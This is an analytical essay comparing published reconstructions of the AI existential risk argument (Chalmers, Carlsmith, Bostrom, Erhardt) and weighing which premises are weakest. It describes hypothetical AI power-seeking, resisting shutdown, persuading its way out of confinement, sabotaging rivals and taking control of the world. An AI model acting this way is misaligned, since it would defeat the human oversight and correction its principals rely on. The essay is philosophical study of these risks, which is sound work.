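# How published reconstructions of the AI existential risk argument differ, and which premises each makes look weakest

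## What it means to reconstruct the argument

The conclusion of the AI existential risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Informally, the argument runs like this. People are building machines that match or beat them at more and more intellectual tasks, and progress need not stop at the human level. A machine far more capable than any person would be very good at achieving its goals. Those goals might not be ours, since engineers do not know how to give such a machine exactly the goals they want. Gaining resources and keeping people from switching it off would help the machine achieve almost any goal. So the machine, or many machines together, might take control of the world, and people might never regain it.

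Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation of machines building a more intelligent one. In a recent survey of the philosophical debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divide the worry about power-seeking machines into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. Short statements of the argument often skip the last question, and readers may not notice the omission at first.

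Writing the argument out as numbered premises helps catch such gaps. Several people have done this, and their lists differ. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that machines far more intelligent than people will follow human-level ones. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends two theses about machine goals that much of the later debate depends on. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises that end in catastrophe by 2070 and gives each a rough probability. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne compress the case into two premises. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that the risk is large, restates the argument to criticise it. Katja Grace,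 who studies the prospects of AI at the research group AI Impacts, writes out the basic case and then lists the gaps she sees in it.

### Premises, validity and conditional premises

In philosophy, an argument consists of premises and a conclusion that they support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines a deductive argument as valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. The argument "All fish can drive; my goldfish is a fish; so my goldfish can drive" is valid but not sound, because its first premise is false.

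Here is an everyday argument in three steps.

1. It will snow tonight.
2. If it snows tonight, the school will close tomorrow.
3. If it snows and the school closes, Maria will stay home from work tomorrow.

Therefore Maria will stay home from work tomorrow. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises. Chalmers says he puts speculative arguments into premises so that one can see what opponents must deny and then assess the drawbacks of denying it.

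Lines 2 and 3 are conditional premises, meaning that one judges them on the assumption that the earlier lines are true. Somebody who thinks snow unlikely can still be nearly certain that snow would close the school. Suppose that Maria's neighbour has a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.5 in snow, 0.8 in closure given snow, and 0.9 in Maria's staying home given both. The probability that all three things happen is the product:

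P(snow) × P(closure, given snow) × P(home, given both) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

A decomposition is a reconstruction that divides the argument into steps so that each can be given its own probability. Carlsmith's list is a decomposition. He marks the conditions with a vertical bar, so "| (1)–(3)" after a premise means that the reader should assume the first three premises when assessing it.

Two mistakes are easy to make in such a calculation. The neighbour might forget the assumption at line 2 and ask only whether the school will close tomorrow. If schools hardly ever close without snow, the answer is about 0.4. Multiplying that by the 0.5 for snow counts the doubt about snow twice, and gives 0.2 for snow and closure together when the right figure is 0.4. The other mistake is to read 0.36 as the probability that Maria stays home. She might stay home for another reason, such as flu, so 0.36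 is the probability of only one route to the conclusion, and the probability of the conclusion is at least that high. Similarly, Carlsmith's overall estimate covers only catastrophes that come about through all six of his premises, and he says that there are other ways to worry about AI.

### Terms that the versions share

Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies, but so could a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems, an outcome usually called disempowerment. Someone who expected AI systems to create a splendid future could accept that they will disempower us but deny that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith therefore makes the link between disempowerment and catastrophe a separate premise.

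Superintelligence is an intellect far above the human level in almost all fields. Chalmers calls it AI++ and describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

An AI system is misaligned if its goals, or the behaviour they cause, are not what its designers intended. Carlsmith distinguishes misaligned behaviour from ordinary failure using the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudges a share price, it is incompetent, but it still has the intended goal. A misaligned system typically pursues an unintended goal competently. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and ordinary failure to an employee giving a bad presentation.

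Bostrom's two theses concern the goals of intelligent machines. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle" go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. He allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system might lack the memory to hold very complicated goals.

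Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is survival. The sand-counter need not value its own existence, but it can't finish the count if someone dismantles it, so it has a reason to prevent that. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system built to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. There are exceptions here too, since money doesn't help an agent whose goal is to do nothing.

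### The choices a reconstructor makes

To reconstruct an argument is to turn ordinary prose into explicit premises and a conclusion, including premises the author left unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) train language models to do this and judge the results by whether the premises state what the author meant, leave out nothing essential, and include nothing that the argument doesn't use. Reconstructions that pass all three tests can still differ. In *Interpreting Enthymematic Arguments Using Belief Revision*, Brun and Rott (2013) point out that interpreting an argument with gaps in it typically has no unique result, partly because interpreters differ in how charitable they choose to be.

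One of their examples is an objection Turing considered, that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, that God has given such a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, and that therefore no machine can think. The argument is invalid as stated, because a machine might get a soul in some other way. An interpreter can make it valid by adding the premise that nothing has an immortal soul unless God gave it one, or the stronger premise that nothing has a soul of any kind unless God gave it one. The stronger premise gives an opponent more to attack. How much to add depends partly on the interpreter's purpose. In eCampusOntario's *A Dialogic Exercise*, a teaching dialogue, Charmides wants the strongest available case for the conclusion and will add evidence to get it, while Lysis wants to know how well the arguer's own premises support the arguer's own conclusion. A critic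 who restates someone else's argument should give readers the kind of reading Lysis wants.

Reconstructing the AI argument starts with settling its conclusion. Chalmers's main argument stops at the arrival of superintelligence, whereas Carlsmith's continues to existential catastrophe. A conclusion that goes further needs more premises. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments they survey as aiming for plausibility rather than proof. A doubt that is enough to reject "catastrophe will happen" may not be enough to reject "there is a serious risk of catastrophe."

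A premise such as "there will be human-level AI" can look weak or strong depending on its deadline. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline to emphasize that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether the claims come true. He adds that the main arguments do not depend on any particular date.

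Which premise is hardest to believe also depends on the kind of system the argument is about. If it is about superintelligence, the claim that such a system will be built is hard to accept, but the further claim that it would overpower humanity is comparatively easy. Carlsmith's argument requires only APS systems (advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness). These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand reasonably accurately how power over people would help them carry out those plans. It is easier to believe that someone will build these systems but harder to believe that they could disempower everyone, and Carlsmith warns that the move from seeking power to getting it is far from trivial.

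A subtler choice is whether to state a claim as possible or as likely. Orthogonality is a claim about possibility. Bostrom notes that it leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, and Carlsmith observes that high intelligence might still strongly tend to accompany certain goals even if it could be combined with any. Bales and colleagues conclude that what matters for safety is the goals future systems will actually have, which depend on what engineers intend and how they train the systems. So it does not follow from "AI could have any goal" that AI will probably have a harmful one. That inference needs a further premise about which goals are likely, and a reconstructor who moves from "could" to "will" without stating it leaves out a premise that a sceptic would want to examine.

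Whoever reconstructs an argument also has to decide where one premise ends and the next begins. Chalmers first states his argument in two premises. On the next page he states it in three, splitting the claim that machines will surpass us into a step up to the human level and a step beyond it. Both versions describe the same machines, but a reader who assigns credences to the second has to judge three premises instead of two, and may spread the doubt they had about one premise over two.

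Finally, a premise can be free-standing or conditional on earlier ones. If "AI systems will seek power over people" is free-standing, anyone who thinks that such systems will never exist has a reason to doubt it. If it is conditional on an earlier premise that the systems exist, that person counts the doubt only once, against the earlier premise, and may then rate the premise about power-seeking quite highly.

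### Three meanings of "weakest premise"

People who call a premise the weakest may mean that they think it is the least likely to be true, that it has the poorest support, or that it is the most disputed. These can be three different premises.

1. The county will build a bypass within five years.
2. If it does, most drivers will stop passing through the village.
3. If most drivers stop passing through, the bakery will close.

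Premise 1 has the lowest credence. The county has published its road budget and its record on similar schemes, and everyone who has looked at them puts the probability at about 0.4. Premise 2 has the poorest support. Everyone puts it at 0.8, but nobody has counted the cars, and the figure comes from a remark by the man who runs the petrol station. Premise 3 is the most disputed. The baker has shown everyone her accounts. Half the village concludes that she lives on passing trade and puts the premise at 0.95, while the other half points to her wedding cakes and puts it at 0.45.

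Which premise to challenge depends on one's purpose. A friend who wants to reassure the baker will mention the county's record. Someone with time to investigate would learn most by counting cars, since a good count could move premise 2 from 0.8 down to 0.2 or up to nearly 1. People at a public meeting will mostly discuss the accounts. Giving a premise a probability of 0.4 doesn't refute the argument, since the baker might sensibly start looking for another building at a probability well below that.

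Critics of the AI argument also make different kinds of complaint. Bales and colleagues ask anyone who expects future AI goals to be essentially arbitrary to state the reasons more clearly. This complaint is about the support for a premise, and it does not include a probability. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose paper Bales and colleagues discuss, accept that orthogonality might hold for intelligence as skill in choosing means. But they argue that a machine would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its goals, and that such a machine might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people can reflect on their goals too, and have threatened large parts of humanity anyway. This disagreement is about the premise itself, and the credence it receives depends on whom one asks.

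### An argument with no safe test

Writing out the argument's premises makes it fairly easy to see which of them an experiment bears on. Nobody can safely test the whole argument by building a superintelligence, because if the conclusion is true, there may be no one left who could correct the mistake. Researchers can, however, test single steps on weaker systems. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. The system learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept collecting them in settings without monsters, where they were useless. This is evidence that training can leave a system with a goal nobody intended, but not that such a system could overpower humanity.

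Checking the structure is therefore one of the few tests that anyone can apply to the whole argument now. It can reveal a missing step or a word whose meaning shifts between premises. But validity alone is easy to achieve. As Ryu and colleagues explain, drawing on earlier work in informal logic, one can make any non-deductive argument valid by adding the line "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." All the uncertainty in the reasoning then moves into that line. A short list of premises with one sweeping "if" may have been made valid in this way, so that "if" is the first thing to examine.

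## Chalmers's argument that superintelligence will follow human-level AI

Chalmers first argues from two premises, that machines more intelligent than any human will exist and that if they do, superintelligence will exist too. The second premise condenses Good's whole account, so Chalmers defends it at length. His fuller, three-premise version, set out below, uses three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence.

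1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.

Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

He calls these the equivalence premise, the extension premise and the amplification premise. "Before long" means within centuries. "Soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, and "before too long" is roughly the sum of the three intervals. Some earlier writers expected faster progress. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021. Chalmers thought the main difficulty was finding the right algorithms, and that in 2010 nobody had come close to doing so.

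Chalmers's long deadlines make his premises easier to accept without making the conclusion trivial. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually make people superintelligent anyway. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers pointed out that scores rising by three points a decade would add about 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but it would leave them far short of AI++.

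Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop building such systems could be a defeater. He deliberately doesn't define it as anything that would prevent superintelligence, because his conclusion would then be the nearly trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

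### The case for each premise

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would result in AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a system that uses the same non-computational processes as the brain, since his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a simulated brain might lack a mind. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour here, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life. His one remaining doubt is that human-level AI may be impossible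 if a nonphysical mind helps to drive the brain and nobody can reproduce it artificially. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

His other argument for equivalence is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied in their commentary that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck. Anyone able to ask how easily intelligence evolves would live on a planet where it had evolved, so its evolution on Earth would be poor evidence that it evolves easily. In 2012 Chalmers still thought the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but he made it secondary to the argument from brain emulation.

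The case for the extension premise is that people will produce AI by an extendible method, which is one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers gives ordinary reproduction as an example of a method that is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent brain. The best argument for the equivalence premise relies on emulation, so it gives the extension premise little direct support. Chalmers offers two responses. If AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it, and people can improve the algorithms behind those processes. Even if emulation comes first, emulated brains running on fast hardware could help look for an extendible method. An opponent could still hold that human intelligence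 is the highest possible, or the highest that humans can create, but Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible.

The amplification premise relies on a chain of machines, each designing the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be whoever or whatever designed it. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some ratio. If every system in the chain can design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least that ratio, and does so, the chain will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. Suppose each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, a ratio of 1.1, and superintelligence means a hundredfold increase. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, and this multiple first exceeds 100 at the 49th generation.

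If the gains instead halve at each step, so that a 10 percent improvement is followed by one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never exceeds about 1.21. Every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about a fifth more intelligent than the first designer, so nothing resembling superintelligence appears.

Which of these happens depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. To support it, he suggests that the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person, though small on the scale of possible minds, let Turing design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. The example gives the thesis some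 support, but it is a single case about designing computers and doesn't show whether the gains would continue over 49 generations. He also notes that the argument needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. He adds that a defender can argue that designing AI is different. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anything that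 persuades us about machines must come from the proportionality thesis.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains converges to a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude shrinking gains, since a machine counts as the next in the chain only if it beats its designer by a fixed amount. This is correct, but it leaves open whether there will always be a next machine. Chalmers's more substantial reply is that speed might make up for shrinking gains. A machine that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, "if not human:mouse, than at least human:dog", even if its algorithms were not much better than ours.

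In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. At least one commentator, Igor Aleksander, touched on it. According to the *Introduction* by the symposium's editor, Awret (2012), Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. More of the critics disputed the equivalence premise, on the grounds that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture, or that the brain is too complex to copy. Equivalence was therefore the most disputed premise in 2012, even though amplification had the least support. Critics have since turned to amplification. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the growth assumptions as scientifically implausible, and evidence is starting to appear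 on how much AI systems speed up AI research.

### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

Chalmers sorts possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three classes. Structural obstacles would stop the chain of machines from growing. Humans might be near the upper limit of intelligence or unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish, which he considers the most serious obstacle in this class. Correlation obstacles would make the explosion uninteresting, because machines might get better at programming without getting better at science, warfare or making peace. Manifestation obstacles, the defeaters, would leave the capacity to build better machines unused, either because circumstances such as a war or an energy shortage prevent its use, or because those who could use it don't want to or others stop them.

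Chalmers takes manifestation obstacles most seriously, and among these he thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. People might lose their appetite for building AI as it got closer, or governments might forbid it. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, perhaps because they saw that doing so was against their interests. He considers none of these outcomes inevitable. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to prevent an intelligence explosion, the consensus was that it would not, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power would produce one first.

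No premise of Chalmers's argument rules out the obstacle he rates highest. Each premise carries the words "absent defeaters", so a reader who is sure that governments will ban advanced AI can still accept all three. To use invented figures, if a reader assumes there will be no defeaters and gives the equivalence premise 0.9, the extension premise 0.9 given equivalence, and the amplification premise 0.8 given both, the product is about 0.65. If the same reader gives avoiding defeaters a probability of only 0.5, which is lower than the figure for any premise, the probability of reaching superintelligence by this route is about 0.32.

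In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) objects that the argument "proves both too much and too little". He thinks that if it worked, it would show that the intelligence explosion has already happened. As Chalmers reports the objection, superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that simulated people would far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them, which would make a defeater predictable. Prinz adds that we may in any case destroy ourselves in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental damage or weapons.

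Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably run the simulations by the million and look only at the statistics afterwards. People in a simulation that no one is watching would pose little danger to its creators, who would have little reason to stop it. He says that Prinz may or may not be right about the ordinary disasters, and that he is content with the limited conclusion that there will be an intelligence explosion absent defeaters.

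This is a fair defence of the 2010 paper, which claimed no more than this. But the concession makes the argument less useful for estimating risk. If Prinz is right about disease and weapons, all three of Chalmers's premises can be true even if superintelligence never exists. Chalmers also can't rule out that AI systems will themselves cause a disaster that ends technological progress. If that happened before anyone reached AI++, it would count as a defeater, so an argument for catastrophe that depends on AI++ would leave out one of the outcomes people fear.

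### From superintelligence to catastrophe

The argument so far does not imply that superintelligence would be bad. Chalmers leaves that question open and asks how designers could improve the odds of a good outcome. They could constrain an AI's internal design, especially its values, or its relations with the outside world.

Chalmers thinks human values are probably the safest to start from, which is a reason to prefer machines based on human brains, but he doubts that these will necessarily come first. In a machine produced by learning or evolution, designers control only the starting state, the algorithm and what they reward, so they influence its values indirectly. Good values could also be lost when machines create their successors. In a crisis, for example, saving the world might require a machine to create a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right. Values can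 also be dangerous without being malicious. If a powerful system values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence, he thinks we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run.

All of this assumes something like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Chalmers associates with David Hume. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, superintelligent machines would presumably be benign. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain.

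The obvious external constraint is to keep the machine in a simulated world until its designers know it is safe. But the machine is useful only if it can affect people, and once they communicate with it, it can try to persuade them to let it out. Chalmers thinks confinement could give people some time to study AI and early AI+, but is almost certainly hopeless against AI++, which could use its knowledge of human psychology to work out what to say. He also warns that commercial and military competition may lead developers to ignore internal or external constraints.

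These remarks are not an argument for catastrophe, and Chalmers doesn't present them as one. Extending his three premises into such an argument would require at least five more premises, each conditional on those before it.

4. No defeater will occur, so AI++ will exist.
5. At least one powerful AI++ will have goals that conflict with human survival or control, or that take no account of them.
6. That system will be able to overpower humanity, and people will not be able to confine or correct it.
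7. It will use this ability, and humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future.
8. That outcome will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Therefore there will be an existential catastrophe.

Chalmers supports these premises very unevenly. He is most confident about confinement, which is half of premise 6. The other half depends on whether the ability to take over the world grows along with the ability to design machines, and he calls the extent of such correlations an open question. On premise 7, Hanson suggests that law and contracts could govern relations between humans and machines much as they govern relations between generations. Chalmers replies that AI+ systems would be so much more powerful than us that they might have little reason to respect our laws, and cites what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Premise 8 is less obvious than it looks,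 because Chalmers observes that if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, there is a case that replacing humans with machines would be objectively good, however bad for the humans.

The largest gap is at premise 5. Chalmers describes several ways a machine could end up with the wrong values, and he expects disaster if a powerful one does. He gives no argument that a powerful machine will probably end up with the wrong values.

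### The request of 2023

Chalmers's argument covers only part of the case for AI ruin, and in 2023 he asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with premises and a conclusion. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He explains that people who expect ruin have adjusted their probabilities in response to many lines of evidence, rather than following a crisp deductive argument, and that the considerations that mattered most vary from person to person. If so, refuting one premise of a reconstruction may do little to change such a person's mind.

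Yudkowsky also joined the conversation. In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Jonathan Erhardt (2023) says the two men partly talked past each other, because Chalmers kept asking how the points fitted together while Yudkowsky kept listing relevant considerations. Chalmers eventually suggested his own version of the argument. Erhardt's version has sixteen numbered lines in four groups and relies on the idea of a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.

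The first group explains why alignment matters. A powerful AI will move the world a long way towards whatever its utility function favours, so if we fail at alignment and that function is hostile to human values, the world will become more hostile to them too. The next group is the core of the argument. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable process for choosing one will most likely choose a hostile one. We will use gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks, by making many small adjustments that reduce error), which is unreliable for this purpose. Therefore we will most likely give AI a hostile utility function.

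The other two groups support steps in the core. Erhardt argues that most utility functions are hostile because resources are limited, and whatever is used to satisfy one is unavailable for another. He also argues that gradient descent is unreliable because it resembles natural selection, which "aimed" at the spread of genes but gave humans various proxy goals instead. He warns that not all of these arguments are deductively valid, and says the one about natural selection may be an argument from analogy.

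Erhardt's version gives reasons for something like premise 5, which Chalmers's argument does not cover. But it assumes that someone will build an AI powerful enough to remake the world, a point for which Chalmers gives a strong argument. It also does not include the claim that humanity will die or lose control, and Erhardt may use "hostile" to mean only that a goal competes with ours for resources, as any two people's goals do.

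A more serious difficulty is the step from "most possible utility functions are hostile" to "an unreliable process will most likely choose a hostile one". That follows if the process chooses more or less at random, but an unreliable process can also miss its target and still land close to it, as natural selection did. It did not make people want as many descendants as possible, but it did make them want food and sex and love their children, all of which tended to produce descendants in the conditions where humans evolved. The comparison with evolution therefore supports Erhardt's claim that training will miss its target, but gives some reason to doubt that it will miss at random. His sixteen-line argument has no premise about whether a near miss would be good enough.

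## Bostrom's case and how its readers have written it out

Bostrom takes up two questions that Chalmers and Erhardt leave open: why a powerful machine would probably have the wrong values, and whether nearly right values would be good enough. His 2012 paper makes an argument about the goals of intelligent machines in general. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) adds an account of how quickly a machine might outgrow human intelligence and how much power this would give it. The book has no numbered list of premises, but several readers have written one, and comparing their lists shows whether people reconstruct the same text in the same way.

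### What the two theses assert

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence at almost any level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". One exception is a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself, because it might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about skill at planning, not rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible goals.

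The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at working out means to his ends. Bostrom makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them.

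These restrictions make the thesis easier to defend, because a critic would have to show that great skill at planning can't exist without good goals. They also make the thesis contribute less to an argument for catastrophe.

Bostrom states the instrumental convergence thesis more strongly in some places than in others. In the paper, he describes certain goals as useful for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". In the book, he replaces "many" with "a broad spectrum". His claim is stronger when he introduces the thesis informally, where he says that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue some of these goals.

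He lists five of them: survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. All have exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. (Bostrom adds that academics sometimes see the same thing in colleagues who get tenure.)

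The exceptions for resources matter most. According to Bostrom, a superintelligence that had no serious rivals and could easily build self-replicating spacecraft would have reason to gather resources without limit, even if it cared only about its home planet. It could use the surplus to defend that planet or to build computers for planning. An agent that lacks the technology, or that faces equally strong competitors, may find that acquiring more resources isn't worthwhile. So the form of convergence that most threatens humanity applies to a machine already far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom's wording of the thesis doesn't include this condition, but in the argument for catastrophe the thesis depends on it.

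Bostrom also says that convergence does not let us predict an agent's particular actions. The claim that an agent is likely to seek resources is weaker than the claim that it is likely to seek them at humanity's expense and succeed. Thorstad later distinguishes three claims that readers can easily confuse here.

### How fast intelligence might grow

Chalmers needs superintelligence to follow within decades of the first machine that surpasses every human. For Bostrom the speed matters more, because it affects whether one machine will get far ahead of the rest. He calls the passage from human-level intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts weeks at most, a slow one lasts many years or decades, and a moderate one falls between them. He concedes that nothing in history has transformed the world so quickly, so the base rate for anything but a slow takeoff is zero. His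 case for expecting a faster one rests on a simple model:

dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it increases. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. This effort can come from the system itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative", since he has no units for any of these quantities.

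An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1, does all the work of improving itself, and applies optimization power equal to its intelligence. Its recalcitrance starts at 2, so at first it gains half a unit of intelligence a year.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of increase | Intelligence after 1 year | Intelligence after 10 years |
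|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | I/2 | 1.65 | 148 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence (2I) | 1/2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises (2/I) | I²/2 | 2 | Passes every finite level as year 2 approaches |

After a year, measurements of these three machines would be fairly similar. After ten years, the first would be about 25 times as intelligent as the second, and the third would have reached the limits of physics long before.

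Bostrom's own illustration resembles the bottom row. He assumes that people apply constant effort and that the system doubles in capacity every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance is falling. Eventually the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does, a point he calls the crossover. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months of the crossover. He stresses that this is only one possible trajectory.

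Bostrom has two kinds of reason for expecting rapid growth. First, optimization power will probably rise, because people invest more in a project that looks promising and because the machine will eventually do much of the work. Second, recalcitrance may be low around the human level. If the software runs on modest hardware, its owners can buy much more hardware. The last obstacle might be a single insight that takes the machine from below human level to far above it. Or the machine might improve quickly by reading. He imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of a computer, and that masters the whole Library of Congress within a few weeks.

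Some readers found these examples unconvincing. In *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion thread from an online reading group on the book, one participant asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before it reached human-level intelligence. Developers would probably have used up cheap hardware and easy reading long before then. Another participant replied that if reasoning were the last of a machine's abilities to reach the human level, the machine would be superintelligent as soon as it did, because its speed and memory would already exceed ours. This is a good reason to expect a jump, but one jump need not lead to continuing acceleration. The development of language models supports the objection about reading, since developers have trained them on much of the public web from early on.

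In another comment in the thread, on optimization power, the commenter argued that people often put more effort into a promising technology, but that this hardly ever makes one project as productive as the rest of the world combined. The commenter's claim was only that the chapter did not do enough to support Bostrom's conclusion, not that the conclusion was false. Bostrom ends the chapter cautiously. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely but does not exclude a slow one.

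### From a fast takeoff to world domination

Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He finds that the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If a takeoff lasts two weeks and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. If it lasts ten years and the rival is a year behind, the two takeoffs will overlap for nine years, and perhaps neither project will ever have an overwhelming lead.

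Rivals can also catch up by copying. Bostrom replies that copying becomes harder when the gap is very large, and that the leader might sabotage its competitors. An AI system can also keep secrets more easily than a human organisation, because it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe and its parts need not have interests of their own.

A machine with a decisive strategic advantage could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He says "could" because someone with great power may choose not to use it. What the machine would do depends on its goals.

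### The argument for catastrophe

The closest thing to a complete argument in *Superintelligence* is about a page long. Bostrom combines the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage with his two theses, and adds that humans are made of useful atoms and depend on many other resources that a machine might want. He concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". He calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" but doesn't put a probability on it, and he says that the reasoning has "loose ends".

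Orthogonality shows only that harmful goals are possible, so the argument also needs a reason to expect them. Bostrom's reason is that simple goals are easier to build. In 2012 he wrote that building a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi was "probably technically easier" than building one that values human welfare, and in the book he calls it "technically a lot easier". Because it is very hard to write a program that measures justice and simple to write one that counts digits, programmers in a hurry might choose the simple goal. This reasoning supports the claim well if programmers write the goal down. He adds that simple goals are also easier for an AI to learn, and this is the claim that needs defending for machines that get their goals from training.

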